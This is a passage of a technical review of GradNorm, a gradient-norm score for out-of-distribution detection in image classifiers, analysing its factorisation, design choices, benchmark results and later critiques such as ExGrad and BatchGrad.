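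So when a network is confidently wrong about an OOD input, the failure that motivates the field, GradNorm depends on the input having small features to detect it. Small features are plausible for OOD inputs in many image classifiers, where each entry of h is an average of activations that have passed through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. *T2FNorm* (2023) takes a positive activation as a sign that some feature of the training data is present, so an image with few of those features should have a small norm. The paper also treats larger feature norms for ID data as the general rule.

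The exceptions are serious, though. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) found that feature norms separated ID from OOD images poorly in the network's last block of layers, whose output GradNorm uses, and much better in the block before it. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein argue that smaller norms for OOD inputs are not a general rule, and that the evidence for such a rule comes mostly from simple networks with a lot of extra training. They found that the average feature norm in SwinV2-B, a strong ImageNet classifier, differed greatly between ID classes. In a network like that, U partly reflects an image's class, so GradNorm would give lower scores to ordinary images from classes with small norms.

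There is also a mathematical reason to be wary of U, because it depends on the scale training happens to give each feature. Suppose two inputs have the features (4, 1) and (1, 3), and equal V. Their U terms are 5 and 4, so the first input scores higher. If we multiply the second feature by 3 throughout the network and divide the weights applied to it by 3, the logits and predictions stay the same, but the U terms become 7 and 10, so the second input scores higher. GradNorm can thus rank a different input as more familiar on two networks that compute exactly the same probabilities. This can't happen with MSP or Energy, which use only the logits.

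### What the temperature does

The temperature appears in the factor 1/T and in the softmax. The factor is the same for every input, so it cannot affect the ranking. Temperature can therefore affect detection only through the softmax in V.

As T approaches zero, the differences between the scaled logits grow without limit. Unless there is a tie for the largest logit, all the probability goes to one class in the limit and V reaches its ceiling. The score then ranks inputs by U alone. In the four-class example, V becomes 1.5 for both the dog and the teapot, so U · V becomes 15 for the dog and 10.5 for the teapot. The dog's score is now only 1.4 times the teapot's, down from about five times at T = 1.

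As T grows, the scaled logits shrink and exp(z_k/T) approaches 1 + z_k/T. Writing z̄ for the mean logit, the probabilities become

p_k ≈ 1/C + (z_k − z̄)/(CT)

and the score becomes

S(x) ≈ (U/T²) · (1/C) Σ_k |z_k − z̄|

At high temperature the ranking is therefore that of U multiplied by the spread of the logits, measured as their mean absolute deviation.

Huang and colleagues tested fifteen temperatures from 0.0625 to 1,024 on their ImageNet classifier. They also tested U and V as scores, each on its own. The table gives FPR95 in percent for some of these tests (lower is better).

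| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U alone | 77.84 | 61.90 | 76.42 | 67.84 | 71.00 |
| GradNorm, T = 0.0625 | 77.70 | 61.87 | 76.42 | 67.80 | 70.95 |
| GradNorm, T = 0.5 | 70.80 | 58.83 | 72.95 | 65.30 | 66.97 |
| GradNorm, T = 1 | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 |
| GradNorm, T = 2 | 58.06 | 41.03 | 55.71 | 65.94 | 55.19 |
| GradNorm, T = 1,024 | 80.85 | 57.05 | 70.41 | 75.16 | 70.87 |
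| V alone, T = 1 | 66.14 | 69.49 | 75.95 | 81.13 | 73.18 |

The first two rows agree to within 0.14 points on every dataset, as the low-temperature limit predicts. V is still useful at T = 1, despite its ceiling. Multiplying U by V cuts the average FPR95 from 71.00% to 54.70%, although V alone does slightly worse than U alone. The two terms evidently make different mistakes on this network, with V the better detector on iNaturalist and U the better one on Textures.

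At high temperatures, AUROC declines and then levels off, at 76.79% for T = 256 and 76.75% for T = 1,024, because the score becomes a different detector. Compared with U alone, that detector is better on SUN (86.09% against 78.74%) and worse on Textures (65.27% against 72.77%). Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to V approaching zero, which they say makes ID and OOD inputs harder to distinguish. That can't be the whole reason, because shrinking every score by the same factor changes neither FPR95 nor AUROC. If the signal vanished, AUROC would fall towards 50%.

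The paper calls T = 1 optimal, and it does give the best average results, but it beats T = 2 by only half a point of FPR95 and 0.18 points of AUROC. T = 2 works better on SUN and Places, while T = 1 works better on iNaturalist and Textures. Since ordinary softmax also uses a temperature of 1, it is a sensible default for anyone without OOD data to tune on.

### Other methods called GradNorm

An older, unrelated method has the same name. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) addresses the training of a single network on several tasks, such as estimating depth and labelling the objects in a room. The network's total loss is a weighted sum of the task losses, and one task can dominate the others. The algorithm measures the L2 norm of each task's gradient at the last layer the tasks share, then adjusts the loss weights during training so that the tasks learn at similar rates.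 Its name is short for "gradient normalization", whereas Huang and colleagues use the name to mean "gradient norm".

Recent papers such as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) and *DAVIS* (2026) still describe the score as Huang and colleagues did. But *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 paper and uses "GradNorm" to mean the L2 norm of the input gradient, with the predicted class as the target and a high value indicating OOD. The gradient, the target, the norm and the meaning of a high score all differ from the original.

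The Python library pytorch-ood adds to the confusion by using the name GradNorm for a simplified version of Lee and AlRegib's method, as described in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm*. This version adds up the squared L2 norms from all the layers and treats a high total as a sign of OOD, without training a detector. According to the documentation, AUROC is often around 50% when the ID and OOD datasets are similarly complex, and users who want only the last layer can apply a filter.

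The code for that filter applies the all-ones label to softmax probabilities, so its loss is C times the cross-entropy with a uniform label. At the last layer, the result is essentially the square of the L2 version of Huang and colleagues' score, but with larger values taken to indicate outliers instead of in-distribution inputs. The filter would therefore make the dog look more like an outlier than the teapot.

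The pytorch-ood library implements the 2021 score as GradNormKL, with the sign flipped so that a high score means OOD. Its documentation gives the gradient at the logits as p_k − 1/C, but the code in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl* uses binary cross-entropy, which adds a term in log(1 − p_k) for every class and so has a different gradient. Restricted to the last layer's weights, the code would give the dog 27.0 and the teapot 3.6 before the sign change, instead of 13.8 and 2.8. The dog's score roughly doubles while the teapot's rises by less than a third, so the two versions differ by more than scale and can rank some pairs of inputs differently.

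## 2021: reported gains, layer choice and other design choices

Huang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on one network, a ResNetv2-101 from Google's BiT-S family of pre-trained classifiers, with ImageNet-1k as the ID data. They resized every image to 480 by 480 pixels and used Huang and Li's four OOD sets. They varied the layer, the target, the norm and the temperature to see how much each choice mattered.

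### Results on ImageNet

The table gives FPR95 in percent for each OOD set (lower is better), followed by the two averages.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 | 79.29 |
| ODIN | 62.69 | 71.67 | 76.27 | 81.31 | 72.99 | 82.56 |
| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 | 82.74 |
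| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 | 62.02 |
| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 | 86.31 |

The abstract reports a 16.33% reduction in FPR95. This figure is in percentage points, from 71.03% for Energy to 54.70% for GradNorm, which is a relative reduction of 23%. AUROC rose by 3.57 points. These gains are large for a score that needs no retraining, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, GradNorm still accepts more than half of the OOD images on average.

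The reported gain also depends on which methods are compared. In a preprint of the paper, Huang and colleagues reported a gain of 10.89 points because they included Generalized ODIN, which retrains the classifier with a different loss and had an FPR95 of 65.59%. The published table includes only post hoc methods.

Both versions leave out KL Matching, which compares the softmax output with a typical output for each class. Huang and Li had tested it in the MOS paper with the same backbone and OOD sets. Its average FPR95 was 54.30%, slightly better than GradNorm's. It did much better than GradNorm on iNaturalist (27.36%) and Textures (49.70%) but much worse on SUN and Places, and its average AUROC was lower, at 83.82%. MOS, which trains the last layer differently, reached an FPR95 of 39.97% and an AUROC of 90.11%. GradNorm's FPR95 was 16.33 points better than that of the next-best method in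 its table, but KL Matching and MOS had already achieved better FPR95 on this benchmark.

On the second ImageNet network, a DenseNet-121, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 41.00%, compared with 51.29% for Energy, but its AUROC was only 0.77 points higher (88.07% against 87.30%). On Places, GradNorm had a better FPR95 than Energy (53.92% against 59.98%) but a worse AUROC (83.04% against 84.29%), so Energy must be the better detector there at some other thresholds. Changing the network also mattered more than changing the score, since Energy's FPR95 was almost 20 points lower on the DenseNet than on the ResNet.

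### Results on CIFAR

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a much smaller network, for 100 epochs. The table again gives FPR95 in percent. LSUN (crop) consists of small patches cut from photographs of scenes.

| ID data | Score | SVHN | LSUN (crop) | Places365 | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 66.09 | 37.73 | 70.05 | 68.23 | 60.53 |
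| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 49.80 | 3.86 | 46.48 | 58.67 | 39.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 20.91 | 9.66 | 89.24 | 28.83 | 37.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | GradNorm | 17.76 | 0.23 | 57.85 | 37.71 | 28.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 86.33 | 66.33 | 87.57 | 90.64 | 82.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 89.03 | 21.90 | 82.55 | 88.81 | 70.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 81.46 | 68.97 | 96.50 | 42.71 | 72.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | GradNorm | 76.77 | 1.12 | 88.74 | 57.75 | 56.10 |

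GradNorm has the best average in both cases, but other methods do better on two of the four OOD sets. Mahalanobis is better on Textures, and Energy is clearly better on Places365. With CIFAR-100 as ID, even MSP is better than GradNorm on Places365, by both FPR95 and AUROC (69.05% against 65.99%). With CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC there is also slightly higher.

This is hard to see in the averages because the gains elsewhere are so large. On CIFAR-10, GradNorm's FPR95 is 32 points lower than Energy's on SVHN and 11 points higher on Places365. Average AUROC improved much less, from 92.59% with Energy to 93.12% with GradNorm. House numbers, small patches and textures look very different from the objects in CIFAR, whereas a Places365 image shows a whole scene. GradNorm may be best at rejecting images with little recognisable content. The paper doesn't include a harder test that would help settle this,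 such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Which layer to use

The BiT ResNet has four blocks of layers before the last linear layer. Huang and colleagues computed the gradient norm for each block, for all the network's parameters together, and for the last layer's weights. The figures are percentages averaged over the four ImageNet OOD sets.

| Metric | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | All parameters | Last layer |
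|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 73.52 | 74.34 | 71.73 | 65.07 | 69.35 | 54.70 |
| AUROC | 76.41 | 76.63 | 78.11 | 85.11 | 81.14 | 86.31 |

The first three blocks perform about equally well, and all are slightly worse than Energy. The last layer beats block 4 by ten points of FPR95 but only 1.2 points of AUROC. Using all the parameters is worse than using block 4 alone, even though they include the last layer.

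The paper reports this pattern without explaining it. The mathematics of earlier layers suggests some reasons, although none of the paper's experiments tests them.

#### An earlier dense layer

A dense layer receives activations x, multiplies them by a weight matrix W and passes the result a = Wx through an activation function. Let δ_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to a_i, which backpropagation computes by working down from the output. It is usually called the backpropagated error. The chain rule gives

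∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i x_j

As at the last layer, this is an outer product, so its L1 norm is the product of two sums, ‖δ‖₁ · ‖x‖₁. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, used the corresponding result for the squared L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂² · ‖x‖₂², to compute the gradient norm of every example in a batch from one backward pass.

The factorisation therefore still holds in an earlier dense layer, but the error is harder to interpret. At the last layer with T = 1, δ_k is p_k − 1/C, and its L1 norm is the output term V. One layer further down, the error also depends on the last layer's weights, written here as W_ki for the weight from feature i to class k:

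δ_i = φ′(a_i) · Σ_k (p_k − 1/C) W_ki

For a ReLU, φ′(a_i) is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. If the network gives all its probability to class c, the sum equals W_ci minus the average of W_ki over all classes. Apart from which units are active, this depends on the predicted class and not on how familiar the image is.

For example, suppose the average weights are zero, and the absolute weights over the active units sum to 2 for class A and 6 for class B. An image confidently classified as B produces three times as much backpropagated error as one confidently classified as A, though both have the same V. With equal activations, the B image would look three times as familiar. Each further layer down adds another weight matrix and another set of active units.

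*Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), which uses gradient norms to choose training examples, argues that the variation between examples comes mostly from the final classification layer because weight initialisation and normalisation keep the other factors fairly steady. If this held for GradNorm, earlier layers would rank images much as V does. V alone has an AUROC of 81.66% on this network, while blocks 1 to 3 have between 76% and 78%. These blocks therefore seem to lose some of the information in the output without adding anything as useful as the feature term U.

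#### Convolutions

Most of a ResNet's layers are convolutions, where even the factorisation fails. A convolution applies the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image, so its gradient adds up contributions from all of them. Rochette, Manoel and Tramel (2019), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive it for a one-dimensional convolution:

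∂L/∂K[d, c, k] = Σ_t x[c, t + k] · δ[d, t]

Here c and d are the input and output channels, k is the place within the kernel, and t is the position. The sum over t comes before the absolute value, so contributions from different positions can cancel.

Suppose a kernel has a single weight and an image has two positions, both with activation 2. If the errors are 1 and 1, the gradient is 2 + 2 = 4. If they are 1 and −1, it is 2 − 2 = 0. The activations and the sizes of the errors are the same in both cases, so the product of their L1 norms is 8 in both. The gradient therefore also depends on whether the contributions from different positions add up or cancel.

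*Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) gives the squared L2 norm for a linear layer applied at many positions, which is equivalent to a convolution whose kernel covers one position:

Σ_t Σ_u (x_t · x_u)(δ_t · δ_u)

This is Goodfellow's product when there is one position. With more positions, it includes terms for every pair of them, and these terms can be negative. Agreement between positions could help to detect OOD images, but it could also vary with the layout of the image. The poor results for blocks 1 to 3 suggest that agreement didn't help much here.

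#### Adding the layers together

Huang and colleagues joined the gradients of all the selected parameters into one vector before taking the norm. The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the L1 norms of its parts, so the score for all parameters adds up the layers' separate scores with equal weight. A layer whose norm varies widely between images can therefore determine the ranking, even if that variation is unrelated to whether the images are in-distribution.

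Suppose an ID image has a gradient norm of 14 at the last layer and 480 in the rest of the network, and an OOD image has 3 and 520. The last layer ranks them correctly, but the totals are 494 and 523, so the OOD image looks more in-distribution. If the earlier layers contributed 500 for every image, they would add a constant and the ranking would not change, so large earlier gradients are not a problem in themselves.

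The paper doesn't give the size of the gradients in each layer, so this explanation remains a guess for the BiT network. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in models that generate images. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, they reported that gradient norms differed by orders of magnitude between layers, and warned that a norm over the whole gradient would hide the signal from layers with smaller gradients. Those models have a different loss and no classes, so the comparison is only an analogy.

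#### Is the last layer always best?

Huang and colleagues claim that taking the gradient at the last layer "will always yield the best performance" of any set of parameters. Their evidence is the table above, which compares six sets of parameters in one network with one ID dataset. They give only averages over the OOD sets, and they did not repeat the comparison for the DenseNet or the CIFAR networks. They also did not try single layers within block 4, or a combination that first puts the layers on the same scale.

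One of their own results suggests that the earlier layers do contain useful information. The noise-trained version of Lee and AlRegib's detector, which beat GradNorm on Textures, used a separate gradient norm from each set of parameters as input. But that detector differs from GradNorm in several other ways, so the earlier layers may not be why it did better.

*GradOrth* (2023) later tested layer choice with a score that projects gradients instead of measuring their norm. On ImageNet, the last layer again did better than all layers together, but only by 1.57 points of FPR95 on a ResNet and 1.52 on a MobileNet, compared with 14.65 points for GradNorm. The last layer looks like a sound default, but how much earlier layers hurt detection seems to depend heavily on how the score combines layers.

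### Uniform or predicted-class target

Replacing the uniform target with the predicted class made the detector much worse. Huang and colleagues reversed the sign of the score for this comparison because the predicted-class gradient is smaller for ID images. On SUN, FPR95 was 48.35 points lower with the uniform target than with the predicted class, which puts the predicted-class version at about 94.8%, close to the 95% expected from random scores.

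They conclude that using information from all the labels is important. The formula for the predicted-class norm, 2(1 − p_max) · U, suggests a simpler explanation. ID images tend to have a smaller 1 − p_max, which lowers the norm, but on this network they also tend to have a larger U, which raises it. MSP, which uses p_max without U, has an FPR95 of 79.98% on SUN, so multiplying by U made detection substantially worse. With the uniform target, both factors are larger for ID images, so both raise the norm.

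A better test of the labels' importance would compare U · V with U · p_max, so that U helps both scores. The paper doesn't include this comparison, but it does show that V by itself is somewhat better than MSP, with an average FPR95 of 73.18% against 76.96% and an AUROC of 81.66% against 79.29%. Both V and MSP use only the output, and the difference between them is small compared with the 18-point reduction in FPR95 from multiplying V by U.

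Huang and colleagues also used the KL divergence as a score and found it significantly worse than GradNorm. They take this as a sign that the gradient space is superior to the output space. But the divergence depends only on the softmax output, so this is another comparison with a score that leaves out U.

### Which norm to use

The choice of norm made more difference than any other except the target. The table gives FPR95 in percent for six of the ten values that Huang and colleagues tried. (Below 1, the formula no longer defines a norm in the strict sense, but it still gives a score.)

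| Norm | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0.3 | 60.30 | 48.53 | 64.10 | 53.21 | 56.54 |
| L0.5 | 65.28 | 51.98 | 67.39 | 41.54 | 56.55 |
| L0.8 | 66.25 | 54.52 | 69.01 | 33.40 | 55.80 |
| L1 | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 |
| L2 | 65.88 | 76.09 | 80.14 | 85.20 | 76.83 |
| L-infinity | 76.42 | 84.41 | 85.01 | 88.40 | 83.56 |

GradNorm performs 22 points worse with the L2 norm, which Lee and AlRegib had used, than with L1. This makes it about level with MSP and almost six points worse than Energy. Huang and colleagues suggest that L1 takes information equally from every entry of the gradient, whereas higher-order norms give too much weight to the largest entries.

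The earlier table gave V for a classifier that divides its probability equally among some of its 1,000 classes. The next table does the same for the output factors of L0.8 and L2.

| Classes sharing the probability | L0.8 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 | 1.998 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 8.45 | 1.98 | 0.315 |
| 100 | 9.18 | 1.8 | 0.095 |
| 500 | 5.62 | 1.0 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the softmax splits its probability among ten similar classes, the output factor hardly falls under L1 but falls by more than two thirds under L2. ImageNet has many groups of similar classes, such as dog breeds, so L2 probably gives many ordinary ID images low scores, as MSP does. The feature factor also changes with the norm, so the output factor may be only part of the reason.

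When the norm's order is below 1, the output factor rises as the probability spreads from one class to a hundred, so under L0.8 a moderately uncertain prediction counts as evidence that the input is in-distribution. This unexpected behavior may explain why the results change abruptly between L0.8 and L1, with FPR95 falling by 16 points on iNaturalist and rising by 28 on Textures.

L0.8 has by far the best AUROC on Textures, 92.07% against 81.07% for L1. Its average is 1.1 points lower than L1's, so L1 must do better on some of the other datasets. The paper doesn't explain the gain on Textures, and it separates U from V only for L1, so its results don't show which factor is responsible.

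### Choices made on the test sets

Huang and colleagues describe GradNorm as "hyperparameter-free", which is true in the sense that a user has nothing to set. But designing the method required choosing the last layer from six sets of parameters, L1 from ten norms, T = 1 from fifteen temperatures and the uniform target from two targets. Huang and colleagues justify these choices with scores on the same four OOD sets they use for their main results, and they mention no separate OOD data for making them.

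How much this overstates GradNorm's performance depends on the design choice. Setting T to 2 instead of 1 would have barely changed the average. The layer and the norm matter far more. GradNorm would have been less than two points ahead of Energy if it had used all the parameters, and behind Energy if it had used the L2 norm.

The table of norms allows a rough check, similar to the three-dataset evaluation that Shafaei and colleagues had proposed. Suppose the designers had chosen the norm using one OOD set and tested on the other three. With iNaturalist, SUN or Places, they would still have chosen L1. With Textures, they would have chosen L0.8, and the average FPR95 on the other three sets would have been 63.3%, instead of 52.5% with L1. Energy's average on those three is 67.8%, so GradNorm would still have beaten it, but by less than a third of the margin it had with L1.

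The DenseNet and CIFAR experiments are better evidence that the design wasn't just fitted to one benchmark. The paper mentions no new tuning for these networks, and GradNorm had the lowest average FPR95 on all of them. But the DenseNet test reused the four ImageNet OOD sets, and the CIFAR tests reused Textures and added another collection of scenes. SVHN and LSUN were the only new kinds of OOD set, and GradNorm had the lowest FPR95 on both.

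## 2022: whether backpropagation is needed, and what it costs

At the last layer, GradNorm equals the feature term U times the output term V, divided by the temperature, and a forward pass computes both terms. Igoe and colleagues asked whether the gradient adds anything to that product. They built several other gradient-based scores and compared them with gradient-free ones. They concluded that GradNorm succeeds because it combines the features with the output, and that this doesn't require computing a gradient.

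### ExGrad

GradNorm averages the gradients over all C labels, with equal weight, and then takes the norm. ExGrad, the main new score in the paper, takes the norm for each label first and then averages the norms, using the network's own probabilities as weights:

S(x) = Σ_k p_k · ‖∂ log p_k / ∂W‖₁

As before, the norm for label k is 2(1 − p_k) · U/T, so the average is

S(x) = (2U/T) · Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)

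Each p_k(1 − p_k) is the variance of a yes-no variable that is "yes" with probability p_k. The sum is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/C, when the output is uniform. The sum is therefore high for uncertain predictions, unlike V, which is high for confident ones.

In the earlier four-class example, the dog has U = 10 and probabilities of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. Its variances sum to 0.115, so its ExGrad score is 2.3. The teapot scores 9.8 and the wolf 1.4. Like GradNorm, ExGrad flags the teapot and misses the confidently misclassified wolf, but a higher ExGrad score indicates OOD.

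For confident predictions, ExGrad at the last layer is about twice the norm of the gradient for the predicted class. If p_max is 1 − ε for a small ε, the variances sum to about 2ε, so ExGrad is about 4εU/T, while the predicted-class norm is 2εU/T. At that layer, ExGrad therefore ranks confident inputs much as the re-learning stress of 2018 does.

### On small networks, the output alone does best

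Igoe and colleagues tested one pre-trained network for each of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 on 10,000 images from each of the other two datasets. On these six dataset pairs, they tried seven gradient scores, computing each from the last layer and again from all layers. The table gives AUROC in percent for the last-layer versions. The U column uses the score that averages the L1 norms over equally weighted labels, because that score ranks inputs by U alone.

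| ID | OOD | U | V | GradNorm | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 93.9 | 99.0 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 60.6 | 81.1 | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 81.7 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 88.6 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.5 | 94.8 | 99.5 | 91.9 |
| Mean | | 85.0 | 93.5 | 90.6 | 92.5 |

V by itself has the best mean, and GradNorm never beats the better of its two factors. Using all the layers lowered GradNorm's mean to 89.2% and raised ExGrad's to 92.6%.

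Two of the test pairs set MNIST against SVHN, but both datasets contain the digits 0 to 9, so an MNIST digit isn't OOD for an SVHN classifier if OOD means belonging to a new class. Without these two pairs, V still leads with 95.1%, but GradNorm and ExGrad tie at about 93.3%. The remaining pairs are all easy because they compare digits with photographs of objects, and the tests use only one network per ID dataset. The tests show that a score without gradients can match the gradient scores on such tasks, but they are too small to rank the scores reliably.

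One of the seven gradient scores is odd enough to deserve a closer look. It averages the gradients of log p_k with the weights p_k and then takes the squared L2 norm. But p_k times the gradient of log p_k is the gradient of p_k, and the probabilities always sum to one, so the average is

Σ_k p_k ∇log p_k = Σ_k ∇p_k = ∇1 = 0

The score should be zero for every image, which would give an AUROC of 50%. The reported mean AUROCs are 74.1% for the last layer and 72.5% for all layers, so they must come from rounding errors or from code that computes something other than the printed formula.

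The average squared L2 norm under the network's own probabilities is nearly the same score as ExGrad. For label k, the squared norm at the logits is 1 − 2p_k + Σ_j p_j². Averaging over labels with weights p_k gives 1 − Σ_j p_j², which equals Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k). The score is that sum times the squared L2 norm of the features h, so it differs from ExGrad only in how it measures the size of h. Its mean AUROC is 91.9%, against 92.5% for ExGrad. Several of the paper's seven scores are variations on one product, so its table provides less independent evidence about gradients than seven unrelated scores would.

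### On ImageNet, the feature norm helps

Igoe and colleagues then repeated the 2021 ImageNet experiment with the same ResNetv2-101 and four OOD sets. They multiplied each of four output scores by U. VarSum is 1 − Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k), which subtracts ExGrad's output term from 1 so that a high score indicates ID. The figures are average AUROC in percent.

| Output score | Alone | Multiplied by U |
|---|---|---|
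| MSP | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| VarSum | 79.9 | 74.8 |
| V | 81.6 | 86.4 (GradNorm) |
| Energy | 82.7 | 87.9 |

Multiplying by U lowered all four averages on the small networks, but it raises three of them here. Igoe and colleagues suggest that large networks are more often overconfident, so their outputs alone are less reliable and the features matter more. That is plausible, though the two experiments also differ in the number of classes, the image size and the OOD data.

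The table also includes a comparison missing from the GradNorm paper. Huang and colleagues argued for the uniform target by comparing it with the predicted class, but in that comparison U helped one score and hurt the other. In the products here, U works in the same direction for both MSP and V, and the product with V is still 4.3 points ahead, so using the whole output distribution helps on this network. One reason may be that V, unlike MSP, stays high when similar classes share the probability.

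U times Energy beats GradNorm on all four OOD sets, by between 0.6 and 2.3 points. This is the strongest result against the need for gradients, because the winning score isn't equivalent to the last-layer gradient norm of the uniform-target loss. However, the product relies on the logits having a suitable overall level, which ordinary training doesn't determine. Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities and predictions unchanged but changes the score from U · E to U · E + cU, where E is the Energy score. A large c makes the score rank inputs by U alone, and if E is negative, larger features lower the score.

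Igoe and colleagues also varied the norm of the features, trying twelve orders from 0 to infinity with each of the four output scores. The best of the 48 combinations, the L0.3 norm times Energy, reached 91.7%, compared with 90.1% for MOS, which retrains the last layer. But they chose the combination on the test sets and say the comparison isn't fair, so 91.7% is what a well-chosen norm might achieve rather than what a user should expect.

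A low-order norm gives a higher score to an input that activates many features, even weakly. The vectors (8, 0) and (4, 4) have the same L1 norm, but their L0.3 norms are 8 and about 40. The gain may therefore mean that ID images activate more features than OOD images, and also activate them more strongly. Huang and colleagues found no such gain from the L0.3 norm, but they applied it to the whole gradient, which changes the output factor too.

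### Why ExGrad fails on ImageNet

ExGrad's average AUROC on ImageNet is 69.4%, about 17 points below GradNorm's. This may be because Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k) tends to be larger for OOD images while U tends to be larger for ID images, so the two factors push the product in opposite directions. VarSum alone reaches 79.9%, so multiplying by U appears to remove much of the output term's ability to separate ID from OOD images.

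U times VarSum reaches 74.8%, which is worse than VarSum alone. This suggests that the explanation above is incomplete. If it were complete, both factors would shift in the same direction on out-of-distribution inputs, and their product should do well. Instead, the product performs much like U. It scores 78.7% on SUN and 72.9% on Textures, while Huang and colleagues had measured 78.74% and 72.77% for U alone on the same network. On the small networks, it stays within about three points of U on every pair.

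The result looks as if VarSum were nearly constant, but its formula allows it to vary. When ten classes share the probability equally, VarSum falls from 1 to 0.1, exactly as MSP does, and multiplying MSP by U improved it. This pattern would appear if the code averaged the variances over the 1,000 classes instead of summing them, though that explanation is a guess. VarSum would then stay between 0.999 and 1. It would still rank images correctly by itself but would have almost no influence in a product. Igoe and colleagues call the result unclear and suspect that the large number of classes is involved. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 74.8% is weak evidence that VarSum and U combine badly.

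### BatchGrad: a test of the relearning hypothesis

The relearning hypothesis attributes large gradients to features that the network would still have to learn. Igoe and colleagues object that the network could reduce the GradNorm loss without learning any features. The loss depends only on how close the output for one image is to uniform, regardless of the outputs for other images, so a crude change such as shrinking all the logits would be enough.

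BatchGrad is their attempt at a loss that does require a working classifier. It adds one labelled training example x_i of each class, with label y_i, to the loss for the test image x:

S(x) = Σ_k p_k · ‖∇[log p_k(x) + Σ_i log p_{y_i}(x_i)]‖₁

Igoe and colleagues reasoned that if gradients reveal missing features, the gradient of the whole network should detect OOD inputs better than that of the last layer, since most of the network exists to extract features. Instead, mean AUROC was 78.7% with all the layers and 92.5% with the last layer only, which is partly why they reject the hypothesis.

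The separate results are less clear than the means:

| ID | OOD | All layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 94.7 | 92.2 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 50.5 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 50.2 | 92.1 |

The two versions perform about equally well on the first four pairs, with means of 92.9% and 92.8%. The whole gap comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the version with all the layers performs at chance. ExGrad reached about 92% on the same network with all the layers, so the deeper gradients contain a usable signal, and adding the training examples destroyed it.

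The formula could produce this result if every entry of G, the summed gradient of the training examples, is larger in magnitude than the corresponding entry for the test image. Each absolute value is then that of G's entry plus or minus a small correction, and the corrections cancel in the average over labels because the weighted gradients sum to zero. The score is therefore ‖G‖₁ for every image, which gives an AUROC of 50%. The paper doesn't report the size of G, and the last layer of the same network shows no such effect, so the cause remains uncertain. But an AUROC of exactly 50% seems more likely to reflect a defect in the score than a property of the features.

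The reasoning also has a gap. Fitting the enlarged dataset would require a working classifier, but the gradient describes only the first small step towards fitting it. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the training examples contribute the same G whatever the test image is. G therefore can't show whether learning the new image would disrupt what the network has already learned.

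BatchGrad counts against one prediction of the hypothesis, that deeper gradients should give a better norm, and on four of the six pairs it finds no difference either way. It doesn't test Lee and AlRegib's own method, which gave a second network a separate norm for each set of parameters instead of one total. The factorisation is stronger evidence against the relearning account of GradNorm, because a score that depends only on h and p can't measure how far the earlier layers would have to change.

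### What a defender of gradients could reply

GradNorm as published does not need backpropagation, because its score exactly equals U · V/T, which can be computed from a forward pass. There are still two possible replies to this argument.

One argument for using the gradient is that it led researchers to multiply an output score by U, the L1 norm of the features. The usual reasons for using MSP or Energy don't suggest multiplying either by U, and Igoe and colleagues arrived at U times Energy by generalising GradNorm's formula. This is a fair point about how researchers find good scores, but it gives a user no reason to backpropagate.

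The reduction is also exact only for the last layer. Gradients in earlier layers depend on activations and weights that U and V do not include, and Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that gradients may contain useful information. In their results, though, using all the layers never raised a score's mean AUROC by more than 1.1 points, and it lowered the mean for four of the seven scores. But they added the layers together, as Huang and colleagues did, which can hide a useful signal in some of them.

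*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) provides somewhat better evidence for using gradients from layers before the last. Its detector computes the gradient of the network's output, projects it onto the directions typical of the training classes and divides the projection's length by the gradient's length. On CIFAR-10, detection improved when the detector used many more parameters than those of the last layer. This result does not support using gradient norms, because the division removes the norm from the score.

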